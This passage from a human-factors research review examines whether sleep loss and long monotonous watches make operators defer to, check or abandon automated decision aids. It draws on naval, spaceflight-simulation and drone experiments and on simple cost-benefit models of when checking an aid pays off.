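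Two studies had people run a simulated industrial process after a night of lost sleep. Hockey, Wastell and Sauer (1998), in *Effects of sleep deprivation and user interface on complex performance*, used the forerunner of AutoCAMS. Sauer and colleagues (2003), in *Performance in a complex multiple-task environment*, simulated occasional night work. Together, the results suggest that tired operators can diagnose and manage faults about as well as rested ones, but with more effort and worse performance on secondary tasks. The tired operators also gathered information in less demanding ways.

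That last result complicates the prediction because verification consists of gathering information. The operators protected the outcome of the main task partly by putting less effort into how they reached it. With a reliable aid, the easiest way to save effort is to accept its diagnosis. The model can therefore predict more checking or less, depending on what the operator regards as the main task. A sailor whose whole job is to identify contacts may treat checking the label as the core of the work and do more of it when tired. A tactical action officer, who is also following the radio and managing weapons, may accept the label without checking it and save effort for everything else.

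Hockey's model is also vague about how effort works. According to *Separating the effects of task load and task motivation*, how effort affects performance remains unclear, and most theories of motivation treat effort as a matter of intensity rather than direction. We can therefore know that a tired operator is trying harder without knowing whether the effort goes into checking the aid or into staying awake.

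Still, other research supports the idea that people can protect demanding work from sleep loss. In *Performance on the Robotics On-Board Trainer (ROBoT-r) Spaceflight Simulation*, volunteers performed simulated spacecraft captures during a night without sleep. Their reaction times on the PVT worsened as expected, but their captures improved slightly. In *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, controllers gave up speed to preserve accuracy.

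A rival explanation, the "controlled attention" hypothesis, does not rely on deliberate effort. It holds that sleep loss most impairs simple, monotonous tasks because they do little to hold a tired person's attention. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* found some support for it. The hypothesis also fits the simulator results, since capturing a spacecraft is more interesting than waiting for a counter to appear. It suggests that tired operators on a warship will be better at keeping up an active search than at monitoring an aid that is nearly always right. Such monitoring also gets worse over long sessions.

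Compensation may also have a time limit. In Hockey's model, prolonged or intense stress can use up the effort that protects the main task, after which performance falls. One night without sleep tests this only briefly. Sailors on deployment have to keep up the effort for months, with some recovery each day, and these studies don't show how long they can. *Effects of caffeine and blue-enriched light on spare visual attention*, a study of simulated space operations, suggests that people who are short of sleep can still do well-practised work but have less attention to spare for an unusual event. A wrong identification from a normally reliable aid is one such event.

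### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute people's acceptance of bad advice to how they divide their attention, which is a better explanation than laziness. Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap. Complacent operators who are busy with other work attend to the tasks that only they can do and leave the automated one unchecked because it seems to need no attention. Someone who accepts a diagnosis without looking at the readings is dividing attention in the same way.

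Experiments with AutoCAMS support this account. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 percent of participants followed it in one study and 75 percent in another. Most of those who followed it had not looked at all the readings needed to check the diagnosis, but a minority had and followed it anyway.

From such cases Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways of making a commission error:

- **Incomplete checking.** The operator never opens the reading that contradicts the aid.
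- **Discounting.** The operator sees the contradiction and decides to believe the aid.
- **Looking without seeing.** The operator opens the right reading but does not take in what it shows.

Fatigue may not affect all three equally. Saving effort would mainly lead to incomplete checking, but looking without seeing could become more common even in an operator who is trying hard. Sleep loss particularly harms performance on tasks where people must respond to unexpected or unannounced changes (*Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task*). A tired operator could therefore open more readings than a rested operator and still miss the important one.

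Something like this may have happened in an experiment by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, reported in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*. They tested whether the extra checking that Manzey's group had seen in sleep-deprived operators would also appear at a bad hour of the day in people who had not been awake all night. Forty-nine participants ran AutoCAMS at either 05:00 or 17:00. The early group looked at oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. The early group also took more steps to check the aid's first wrong diagnosis than they had taken to check a correct one, but the afternoon group did not.

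The additional checking did not measurably change the result. Across both groups, only 17 percent of repairs were correct when the aid was wrong, compared with 89 percent when it was right, and the time of day had no significant effect. Although checking more often is a sign of care, it does not show that the operator catches more errors.

In a second program, the participants steered a cursor, managed fuel, answered radio calls and watched for warning lights all at once. They noticed only 64 percent of the red lights at 05:00, compared with 85 percent at 17:00, and the drop appeared only when the steering was difficult. People generally rate the lights as the least important of the four tasks. Across the two programs, then, participants monitored more at the early hour when monitoring was central to the job and less when it was marginal, as Hockey's model would predict.

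The result for the lights is somewhat uncertain, since the lights were one of several measures and most of the others did not change. The experiment also tested the effect of the body clock more than that of lost sleep. No one had to stay up all night, although students who arrived at 05:00 had probably slept less than usual.

### When a check pays

A simple model shows how these arguments can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose an operator can either accept an aid's output or check it first. Checking is worthwhile when

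(1 − p) × d × L > c

where p is the aid's accuracy, d is the chance that a check catches an error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong output, and c is the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the loss that a check prevents on average. Effort-saving works through c, lapses of attention through d, and the wish to protect the main task through L.

The numbers below are invented. L and c are in the same arbitrary units, and the aid is right 95 percent of the time.

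| Operator | d | L | Average gain from a check | c | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.9 | 100 | 4.5 | 2 | Yes |
| Tired | 0.6 | 100 | 3.0 | 3.5 | No |
| Tired and more afraid of error | 0.6 | 150 | 4.5 | 3.5 | Yes |

Fatigue stops the second operator from checking only because it makes checks both more tiring and less effective. If it raised the effort of a check to 3.5 but left the operator just as good at catching errors, the gain of 4.5 would still exceed the effort. If it reduced the gain to 3.0 but made checks no more tiring, the gain would still exceed the effort of 2.

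By the same formula, checking stops being worthwhile once the aid's accuracy, p, rises above 1 − c/(d × L). With a loss of 100, that point is about 98 percent for the rested operator and 94 percent for the tired one. Both should check an aid that is less accurate than 94 percent, and neither should check one that is more accurate than 98 percent, so fatigue changes the decision only between those values. An experiment with a very poor or an almost perfect aid could therefore find no effect of fatigue on checking, even if the effort-saving argument were correct.

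It is uncertain whether tired people fear errors more. Results from Killgore (2007) and Chaumet and colleagues (2009) suggest that people become less willing to take risks after up to 36 hours without sleep. A sailor might react the same way, or might be too tired to think about consequences at all.

The formula also leaves out the harm a bad check can do. Out of 1,000 outputs from this aid, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The tired operator's checks catch 30 of the wrong ones. If the checks also lead the operator to reject just 3 percent of the right ones, that adds 28 or 29 mistakes. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, nearly all the benefit of checking disappears.

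Real operators do not calculate, and fatigue may make their choices less consistent. *The impact of sleep loss on decision making* (2025) reanalysed earlier data and found that sleep loss made people less sensitive to the value of their options and more erratic in choosing between them. A tired operator would therefore skip some checks that are worth making and make others that are not. The effect on the total number of checks would depend on how much the operator checks when rested. Fatigue would tend to reduce checking in someone who normally checks nearly everything and increase it in someone who checks almost nothing. Two experiments could thus find opposite effects on checking even if fatigue had affected both groups' decision making in the same way.

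### Sensible reliance and bias

A tired operator can be right to agree with an aid more often. Suppose an operator working alone identifies 92 percent of contacts correctly when rested and 80 percent when tired, while the aid is right 90 percent of the time in both cases. An operator who had to choose one or the other should trust their own judgement when rested and the aid when tired.

The table shows this calculation for a choice between two labels, assuming that the operator is equally likely to be right whether the aid is right or wrong. It includes the rates of misuse (accepting wrong outputs) and disuse (rejecting right ones).

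| Operator | Misuse | Disuse | Contacts identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, follows own judgement | 8% | 8% | 92% |
| Tired, follows own judgement | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Tired, always follows the aid | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The operator who always follows the aid has maximum misuse and zero disuse, the clearest possible pattern of deference, yet makes half as many mistakes as the equally tired operator who ignores it. Researchers can therefore use misuse and disuse to show that tired people defer, but not that they are wrong to. Reliance becomes bias when the operator would do better by relying on the aid less. To find out whether that is the case, researchers have to measure how accurate the same people are without the aid, both rested and tired.

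An aid's average accuracy can also hide poor performance in the cases that matter most. An aid that is right about 90 percent of all contacts might do much worse with friendly aircraft whose IFF equipment has failed. Mistakes differ in severity too, and wrongly labelling an airliner hostile can kill everyone aboard. Following the aid may therefore be sensible on most nights but indefensible just before a missile launch.

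Operators usually have a third option: checking only when their own judgement and the aid's disagree. In the example, the tired operator and the aid disagree on 26 contacts in every 100, and the aid is wrong about eight of those, or nearly one in three, compared with fewer than one in 30 when they agree. With the invented values used earlier, checking a disagreement gains the tired operator about 18 units for an effort of 3.5, so even an exhausted operator should check. But this approach requires operators to form their own judgement before accepting the aid's, and automation bias removes that step.

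### Observations that would separate the explanations

Counting checks cannot show why tired operators make more or fewer of them. Researchers would also need to vary how much work a check takes, add or remove a competing task, and record which readings each operator opened before accepting a wrong output. The explanations predict different results under those conditions.

| Observation | Saving effort | Protecting the main task | Looking without seeing |
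|---|---|---|---|
| Each check takes more work | Tired operators drop the costliest checks | Checks continue and reported effort rises | Checks continue but catch less |
| A second task competes | Checking falls, and falls even without a second task | The second task suffers first | More errors despite similar checking |
| The aid is wrong | Operators accept it without opening the key reading | Operators open the reading and reject the output | Operators open the reading and accept the output |

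The middle column applies only if operators regard checking as part of the main task. Experimenters could test this by telling half the participants that their job is to verify every diagnosis and the other half that their job is to clear alarms quickly. If Hockey's model is right, fatigue should maintain or increase checking in the first group and reduce it in the second. If tired people simply avoid effort, checking should fall in both groups.

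Another test would require following the same operators through a week or more of restricted sleep while they use an aid that is occasionally wrong. If they are compensating for fatigue, their performance should hold up at first and then deteriorate as short nights accumulate, with side tasks failing before the main one.

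## Experiments with sleep-deprived operators

One of the most direct tests of whether sleep loss makes people defer to a decision aid found that tired operators checked the aid more than rested ones and followed its wrong advice less. A later experiment found no clear change in how often trained naval operators accepted false cues. But both experiments kept people awake for only one night, and studies of how tired people use advice, feedback and each other's help are less reassuring.

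### A night shift in a simulated space capsule

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin published the first experiment in 2011. It used AutoCAMS, the life-support simulator whose readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them. When an alarm came on, the operator chose a repair from a menu and then controlled the faulty subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. After a wrong choice, the alarm stayed on and the manual work continued until the operator ordered the right repair. As side tasks, operators had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a "communication link" icon that appeared about twice a minute.

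The group tested 32 engineering students with two versions of the aid. For 16 students, the aid only diagnosed the fault. For the other 16, it also carried out every step of the response once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

Each student worked two sessions a week apart, one from 10:00 to 14:00 and one from 04:00 to 08:00. They got up at 08:00 before each session, so they had been awake for about 20 hours when the night session began. Half the students did the day session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Students had the aid only in the middle three blocks.

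Over the two sessions, the aid diagnosed 36 faults correctly. It misdiagnosed the 37th, which came at the end of the fourth block of the second session, so half the students encountered its only error by day and half at night.

| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated sleepiness, from 1 to 7 | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Average reaction time on the PVT | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
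| Share of the necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The longer delay before ordering a repair is weak evidence of care, because tired people do most things more slowly. The share of readings opened is better evidence, since slowness alone would not make anyone open more. The degree of automation did not affect either measure or the number of students who followed the wrong diagnosis.

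Of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis by day, seven followed it. They had opened about 76 percent of the necessary readings on average, and they checked less as the session went on. The nine who caught the error had opened about 95 percent. For the wrong diagnosis itself, the seven opened 61.5 percent of the necessary readings on average, and the nine opened all of them. By the effort-saving argument, tired operators should check incompletely, but here incomplete checking developed in rested ones. Students working at night kept checking at a high rate throughout.

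The students took extra care, but one of their two side tasks suffered. By day, they responded to the communication icon faster with the aid (1.91 seconds) than without it (2.01 seconds). At night, their responses slowed as the session went on, even in the blocks with the aid. They also rated the night session as more effortful. On the other side task, their records of the carbon dioxide level did not differ significantly between day and night.

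Another drawback appeared when students went back to working without the aid. Those with the more automated version found the right repair as quickly at night as by day while it was running, but in the last block, without it, they took considerably longer at night. Students whose aid only named the fault showed no such gap, although they had been slower at night when they first used it. The statistical support for this pattern is borderline. If it is real, the most automated aid helps a tired crew most while it works but also leaves them least able to manage if a power failure or battle damage disables it at 05:00.

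Manzey's group offers two explanations for the extra checking. One is Hockey's compensatory control, in which tired people protect the main task. The other is that clicking through readings helped the students stay awake. In that case, the group notes, the effect may appear only when the workload is low. A tactical action officer with three radio circuits to follow doesn't need extra checks to keep busy.

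### How much weight the Berlin result can bear

The comparison between seven students and one is fragile. The group calculated a probability below 2 percent of seeing such a gap if sleep loss made no difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 4 percent. If one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, that test would give 11 percent, and the difference would no longer be significant. The finding that students opened more readings at night is more reliable, because it compares each of the 32 students with themselves.

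The design also confounded the time of the error with the order of the sessions, because students who encountered the error by day had worked their first session at night. They might have learned to rely on the aid while exhausted and carried the habit into the day session a week later, in which case fatigue would still have caused their deference. This seems unlikely, since students generally checked more at night, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

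The instructions probably mattered more. Before the first session, the researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. This made checking part of the main task, and Hockey's model predicts that tired people will keep checking under that condition. The experiment did not test operators who are ordered to clear contacts quickly, or who have been told only that the system works.

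Checking was also easy. Faults came about every seven minutes, and each diagnosis took only a few clicks to verify. The Berlin students had enough work to stay engaged but not so much that they had to choose between tasks. A sailor watching an automated system may have much longer stretches with nothing to do. NASA describes an experiment in which people supervising a simulated self-driving car felt sleepier and reacted more slowly than when they drove it themselves, and the difference was larger in those who had slept less.

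The students' impairment was mild by at least one measure. At the start of the night session, they were 16 milliseconds, or about 5 percent, slower on the PVT than by day. They were probably more impaired by the time of the wrong diagnosis nearly three hours later, since their sleepiness ratings kept rising. Clegg and colleagues also cite their own meta-analysis, in which sleep deprivation harmed performance about three times as much at night as by day.

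Clegg's experiment at 05:00 is the closest to a repetition of the Berlin study, but it supports only half of the result. Participants tested at the early hour monitored more but made no better repairs when the aid was wrong. Once the aid had failed, the early and late groups monitored at similar rates, so a single visible error may have influenced behaviour more than the hour did. There is therefore evidence from two experiments that tired operators check more, but from only one, with 16 people in each group, that they catch more errors.

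### Naval operators searching for targets on the seabed

Smith and colleagues tested active-duty personnel with formal training in undersea threat detection on a close copy of their task. They recruited 41 people and analysed data from 36, after excluding five who might not have stayed awake throughout. The operators scrolled through sonar scans from real practice missions, to which the researchers had added artificial targets. Each set of scans contained ten targets, five of which were the type the operators had orders to find. The aid circled only objects that seemed to match that type. Operators accepted or rejected each circle, classified the object and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

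Each operator did four sessions of up to three hours, at 07:00, 18:00, 00:30 and 07:00 the next day. Half the operators worked without the aid in the first session, and the other half worked without it in the second. Every operator had the aid in the other three sessions. Caffeine, nicotine and naps were forbidden. By the last session, self-rated sleepiness had risen from 4 to 8 on a nine-point scale, and the average alertness score from the SAFTE model had fallen from 83 to 58, below the warning level of 70.

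The table shows the sessions with the aid. Different operators make up the first two columns, while the last two include everyone.

| Measure | 07:00, rested | 18:00, rested | 00:30 | 07:00, after a night awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 81% | 78% | 81% | 78% |
| False cues accepted (misuse) | 31% | 23% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct cues rejected (disuse) | 21% | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
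| Minutes to finish | 112 | 94 | 84 | 73 |

Smith and colleagues combine the two rested groups into one baseline. In that baseline, operators found 79 percent of targets, and the rate hardly changed overnight. They accepted 27 percent of false cues when rested, 21 percent at 00:30 and 23 percent the next morning. On average, misuse did not rise, although it should have if fatigue had made operators either careless or more deferential.

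Smith and colleagues conclude that misuse, or accepting false cues, did not change with fatigue, but their data neither show a change nor rule one out. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. It favoured no change by about 11 to 1 for the rate of finding targets and by nearly 10 to 1 for rejecting correct cues. For accepting false cues, the factor was 1.01, so the data fitted both possibilities about equally well.

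#### Practice and fatigue

Every operator was most tired in the sessions where they had the most practice. If practice taught them to reject false cues while fatigue led them to accept more, the two effects could have cancelled out. The same problem affects *Performance on the Robotics On-Board Trainer (ROBoT-r) Spaceflight Simulation During Acute Sleep* (Wong, Pradhan and colleagues, 2020), the study in which simulated spacecraft captures improved slightly during a night awake.

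The two rested columns suggest that practice mattered. Operators who used the aid in their first session accepted 31 percent of its false cues, compared with 23 percent for those who had already searched one set of scans without it. The comparison is between different people and the gap could be due to chance, but it is larger than any later change. From 18:00 to the next morning, acceptance of false cues stayed roughly level while alertness fell steeply. Fatigue may have had no effect on acceptance, or it may have offset further learning.

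With the aid, operators took 103 minutes on average when rested and 73 after the night awake, a drop of 29 percent. This change is just as hard to interpret, because they may have become more efficient or may have hurried so they could go to bed. The experiment did not measure how closely they examined each circle before accepting it, so it cannot show whether they checked less. A group that did all four sessions rested, spread over two days, would show how much of the change was due to practice.

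#### The missing session

None of the operators searched without the aid while tired. Smith and colleagues left out the overnight session this would have required because these specialists were available only for a short training period. The experiment therefore shows that tired operators' performance held up with the aid, but not that it would have dropped without it. The researchers doubt that the aid was the reason, since operators in their earlier experiment also maintained their performance through a night awake without one. They think experience and learning are more likely explanations. Rested operators found 79 percent of targets both with and without the aid.

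Without that session, nobody can say whether accepting 23 percent of false cues was too much. The aid's accuracy is also unknown, because Smith and colleagues matched it to systems in service and keep its error rates secret.

#### Confidence and trust

Metacognitive sensitivity, which measures how well confidence separates right calls from wrong ones, fell from 0.75 at baseline to 0.70 after the night awake. A score of 0.5 would mean that confidence carried no information. At 0.75, a randomly chosen correct call would have a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one about three times in four, counting ties as half. The decline came from the errors, as average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46 while confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6. This could matter because commanders use the ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a suspected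 mine.

Smith and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue, but most of the apparent fall comes from the high score of the rested operators who used the aid at 07:00. They scored 0.78, while the rested operators who used it at 18:00 already scored 0.71. The difference between these two groups is statistically weak, like the one for false cues, but it is a reason to be cautious about blaming fatigue, because the change may have come before the operators were tired.

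Trust in the aid also fell, from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, while distrust, which the questionnaire measures separately, did not change. Operators had by then encountered the aid's false cues in three long sessions, which could have lowered their trust even without sleep loss. A navy that monitored its crews' trust by questionnaire would have seen an apparent problem develop overnight, even though operators kept accepting the aid's cues at much the same rate.

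A third experiment directly studied automation use under sleep loss. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Quantifying and Developing Countermeasures for the Effect of Fatigue-Related Stressors on Automation*, registered as trial NCT02755493, enrolled 22 people and ran from April 2016 to May 2018. TRACLabs' *Automation Countermeasures for Fatigue* describes what appears to be the same project, in which operators supervised a NASA humanoid robot on a simulated planetary mission, both when rested and when sleep-deprived. The team also set out to develop automation that adapts to a tired operator. Neither the registration nor the TRACLabs description gives any findings. So few experiments have studied this question that results from even 22 people could change what the evidence suggests overall.

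### Advice that nobody can check

The clearest sign that lost sleep can increase deference comes from an experiment on human advice. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Häusser, Leder and colleagues had 96 students estimate the flight distances between pairs of European cities. Forty-six had been awake for 24 hours, and the other 50 had slept normally. After each estimate, the student saw one from either of two advisers, both earlier participants, and could then revise their own. Students always knew which adviser's estimate they were seeing, and that one adviser ranked 7th out of 100 for accuracy and the other 52nd. The better adviser's estimates were off by 16 percent on average and the mediocre one's by 55 percent.

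The researchers measured how far each student moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

A student who first guesses 1,000 km, receives advice of 1,400 km and settles on 1,200 km has given the advice a weight of 50 percent. Sleep-deprived students gave advice an average weight of 43 percent, compared with 34 percent for rested students. Most of the difference came from the mediocre adviser, whose advice was given a weight of 22 percent by rested students and 34 percent by sleep-deprived ones. For the good adviser, the weight rose from 47 to 53 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

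Listening more to the good adviser did not make the tired students less accurate. Their first estimates across all the distances were slightly worse than the rested group's, with errors of 52 and 46 percent. After the good adviser's advice, the two groups were about equally accurate, with errors of 23 and 24 percent. The mediocre adviser was no more accurate than the students, and giving his estimates more weight brought no extra benefit. After his advice, the tired group's errors fell by 5 percentage points and the rested group's by 8, but that difference was not significant.

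Häusser's students deferred more when tired, while Manzey's checked more. A plausible reason is that only Manzey's students had a way to check. Häusser's students were estimating flight distances and could not look up the answer, so they could only decide how much weight to give their own guess and someone else's. People who know their judgement is worse than usual might reasonably verify advice if possible and otherwise rely on it. No single experiment has compared the two situations. If this explanation is right, the risk at sea is greatest where independent evidence is scarce, for example when an aid labels a distant contact that is not transmitting anything the crew can analyse.

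In the experiment by Häusser and colleagues, the advice came from people, and the students had to give their own estimate before seeing it. Many decision aids show their answer first, which makes it easier to skip making an estimate. The researchers expect sleep loss to have a stronger effect when advice is more directive, as a recommendation to fire would be, but they did not test this. They also did not measure confidence, so their suggestion that tired people take advice because they doubt themselves remains a hypothesis.

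A small U.S. Army study of drone operators had a different result. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) gave 22 operators an hour-long simulated mission with an aid that flagged armoured vehicles. The aid was 90 percent accurate for half of the operators and 70 percent accurate for the rest. Most of the operators had already been on duty for more than 12 hours. Those who reported the most fatigue trusted the 90 percent aid more, and the 70 percent aid less, than less tired operators did. If tired operators are more sensitive to an aid's quality, they should be less likely to follow a bad one.

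Häusser's tired students distinguished less between the good and the mediocre adviser. The weights they gave the two differed by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for the rested students. The Army study provides much weaker evidence. It divided 22 people among three levels of fatigue and two levels of aid accuracy, an average of fewer than four per group. The operators rated their fatigue after the mission, so working with a poor aid may have made some of them feel worn out. The standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the two aids. Wilson and colleagues designed the study to prepare for a later experiment on fatigue, and its findings on fatigue are exploratory.

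### Noticing that an aid has become unreliable

An aid can also get worse during a deployment, because a sensor degrades or an enemy learns what the system looks for. The crew then has to notice that cues they were right to accept earlier are now often wrong. The Berlin experiment included only one error, and Smith and colleagues kept the aid's error rates constant, so neither tested how operators adjust to such a change.

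An experiment at Washington State University suggests that severe sleep loss can badly impair people's ability to adapt when circumstances change. Ferguson, in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, describes how 26 adults lived in a laboratory for six days, during which 13 of them, chosen at random, stayed awake for 62 hours. Participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each one. They were rewarded for responding to some numbers and for holding back on others, and had to learn from the results which were which. After both groups began to get it right, the researchers reversed the rule without warning. Rested participants adapted within 8 to 16 numbers, while the sleep-deprived group was still getting almost none right after 40.

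The equivalent on a warship would be a crew that keeps accepting an aid's labels after the aid has begun to fail. This would look like deference, but the cause would be a failure to learn from results. The comparison is limited because participants were awake for 62 hours, far longer than most sailors endure, and had to respond almost instantly. They also received clear feedback after every choice, whereas a sonar operator who accepts a false cue may not find out for hours, if ever. Delayed feedback would make it harder for even a rested operator to notice that an aid had changed, and the experiment does not show how much harder fatigue would make it.

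Colleagues are another safeguard, since much of the checking in a CIC consists of asking someone else, but a busy or tired person may not volunteer what they know. *Sleep deprivation impairs teamwork, productivity* (Lutton, 2026) reports an experiment in which Ellyse Greer of the University of South Australia and colleagues kept 22 people awake for 62 hours and had them play a team game developed for NASA. Players earned points by dragging objects into a target zone and lost a point each time an object hit an invisible barrier. Each player could see some barriers that their teammates could not. Revealing one helped the team but took several seconds that the player could have spent scoring.

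Players were noticeably less willing to reveal barriers after 21 hours awake, and their teams' output had dropped sharply by 36 hours. They also overestimated how well their teams were working. Cooperation began to decline after about as many hours awake as the Berlin students had reached when they were checking their aid so carefully. A tired sailor might likewise verify everything on their own screen but fail to mention that another console shows the "hostile" contact climbing away. The Berlin experiment could not have detected this problem because the students worked alone. Greer's game did not include a decision aid, so the sailor example is an inference from one kind of help to another.

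### One night awake and weeks of short sleep

Measured by sleep pressure, the Berlin night session resembles an ordinary night at sea. Under the two-process model, a person who wakes rested at 08:00 reaches a sleep pressure of about 0.70 by 04:00 the next morning and 0.76 by 08:00, while a sailor who regularly sleeps five hours goes to bed at 0.73. However, the model has no term for harm that builds up over months. The sailor in the model settles into a repeating cycle within days, so the model predicts that the sixth week of a deployment will be no worse than the second.

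*Sleep restriction alters the integration of multiple information sources in probabilistic decision-making* (2024) provides the best reason to expect sleep restriction and total sleep deprivation to have different effects, because it tested both with the same task. To do the task well, people had to combine what they already knew about how likely something was with new evidence, as a CIC operator does when weighing the fact that most aircraft on a route are airliners against a contact's speed. In the first of two experiments, people relied less on both kinds of information after sleep restriction but showed no significant change after total sleep deprivation. In the second, which tested only sleep restriction, they relied less on the new evidence, especially in the morning.

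If that finding holds for decision aids, a run of short nights could impair an operator's use of information, while a single night without sleep might not. The finding does not show whether operators would defer to the aid more or less. An aid's label is also information, so operators who give less weight to everything might follow the aid less. If they mainly neglected the readings that contradict it, they would follow it more. Sleep loss did not make people less accurate in either experiment, which suggests that researchers who look only at results can miss changes in how people use information.

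Compensation also depends on people knowing that they are impaired. After one night awake, the impairment is hard to miss, as the sleepiness ratings from Berlin and the naval experiment show. Häusser and colleagues cite earlier work in which sleep loss lowered people's confidence along with their performance. People may be less aware of their impairment after a series of short nights. *Strategy Development Pilot Study of Sleep-Restricted Operators Using Small Satellites with Displays* (Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues, 2018) cites research showing that several nights of restricted sleep can impair thinking roughly as much as a night without sleep, and that people's sense of their own sleepiness does not match their decline. A sailor who has come to see tiredness as normal has less reason to take extra care.

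Schneider and colleagues ran a pilot study that resembles a sailor's week more closely than the experiments that kept people up for one night. Eight people steered two small satellites around simulated debris on a laboratory floor, once after three nights of nine hours in bed each and once after three nights of about four. Some did the rested session first and others the short-sleep session. In half the trials, the display also showed where the satellites would be in three, six and nine seconds and warned of objects that were too close.

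The order of the sessions mattered more than how much people had slept. In the second session, the people who had started rested were now tired, but they still kept their satellites from colliding or leaving the area for 56 seconds on average, compared with 43 for those who had started short of sleep. Only the group that had started rested benefited from the extra information on the display when judging how the satellites were moving. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people who learn a task rested understand it better and can still use that understanding when tired. With eight people, chance differences in skill could explain a lot of this. But sailors often learn new systems at sea, and if the result holds, a crew trained on an aid during a tiring exercise might never use it as well as one trained ashore after proper sleep.

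The satellite display gave no wrong advice, so the study could not measure deference. Three short nights are also far fewer than the weeks or months of a deployment. For now, the Berlin result applies best to a rested crew on its first night without sleep that has recently been warned about the aid's errors and has time to check each diagnosis. It is much weaker evidence about a crew in the sixth week of a deployment, whose members may no longer notice how tired they are and may not have seen the aid fail for a month.

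## Experiments on long and monotonous sessions

A sailor who has slept well can still tire during a watch if the work is long and uneventful. Researchers have studied this kind of fatigue mainly with students in simulators, and the results seem to depend on what the person still has to do when using an automated aid. Students who had to confirm or change every recommendation from an aid followed its recommendations less often as a two-hour session went on. People who only had to watch a car drive itself became sleepier and less engaged, and reacted more slowly in an emergency.

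### Two hours with a drone aid

In *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* (Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues, 2016), 131 students each ran a two-hour simulated mission with several surveillance drones. The drones flew by themselves and sent back two kinds of image. In one, students counted green diamonds among other shapes, and an automated aid highlighted its answer among eight possible totals. In the other, the aid drew red boxes round the tanks it classed as enemy and recommended whether to authorise a strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in proportions and gun length. Students had 30 seconds to confirm or change the aid's answer on diamonds and 20 seconds on tanks.

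The aid was right 86.7 percent of the time for 67 of the students and 60 percent for the other 64. Each kind of image arrived about once every two minutes, and smaller jobs brought the total to about two tasks a minute. The researchers chose this slow pace to cause fatigue through monotony. Students' ratings of their own energy, motivation and concentration fell by 1.3 standard deviations over the mission, a very large drop, but they did not become more distressed.

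Accuracy on the diamonds dipped in the first hour and then mostly recovered. Accuracy on the tanks fell more in the second hour. The table shows the change in accuracy from the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations.

| Minutes into the mission | Aid right 86.7% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
| 60–75 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
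| 75–90 | −1.02 | −1.04 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99 |
| 105–120 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

The recovery in the last 15 minutes suggests that students had been holding back effort rather than losing the ability to do the task. They could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. But each student received only seven to nine tank images per 15-minute period, so a few hard ones could explain some of the swings.

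Students trusted the more accurate aid more. Over time they followed both aids less often, which is the opposite of what the effort-saving argument predicts, and the drop was smaller for the more accurate aid. The decline was clearest for the tanks, and there was no clear trend for the diamonds. At the start, students confirmed the aid's answers more often than its accuracy justified, but by the end they confirmed them less often than it justified.

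The share of recommendations that people follow does not by itself separate misuse from disuse. In the tank task, however, there were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation gave the right answer. If p is the aid's accuracy, m the rate of misuse and r the rate of disuse, then:

- share of recommendations followed = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)m
- share of correct answers = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − m)

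Adding the two lines gives 2p(1 − r) + (1 − p), which does not contain m. If students followed the aid less and also gave fewer correct answers, while the aid stayed equally accurate, disuse must have risen. This happened on the tanks for much of the second hour. In the last 15 minutes, students' accuracy was back at its starting level but they still followed the aid less than at first, so misuse had fallen while disuse was still higher. They were rejecting more of the aid's advice, both good and bad, which is the opposite of deference. The calculation is approximate because the aid's accuracy varied a little from one period to the next.

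### Why tired people might drop an aid

The researchers suggest that students came to treat the aid as one more task. Using it well requires examining the tanks, looking at the aid's boxes and deciding what to do if the two disagree, while ignoring it leaves only the tanks to examine. A tired person might therefore save effort by ignoring the aid, even though its advice would have helped. Matthews, one of the researchers, labels the finding "task-shedding", followed by a question mark, in the slides *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*.

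The title is rightly phrased as a question, because the experiment did not record how students reached their decisions. How disengaged, distressed or worried they felt at the end also did not predict how often they had followed the aid in the second hour. If fatigue caused the decline, the most disengaged students should probably have shown the largest decline.

Learning is another possible explanation. By the second hour, students had seen more of the aid's mistakes, especially those whose aid was wrong 40 percent of the time, and that group was quicker to stop following it. The students had already practised with the same aid during an hour of training, so learning is less likely to explain everything. A comparison group that judged the same images in short sessions with long rests between them would help separate learning from fatigue.

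### Too much work instead of too little
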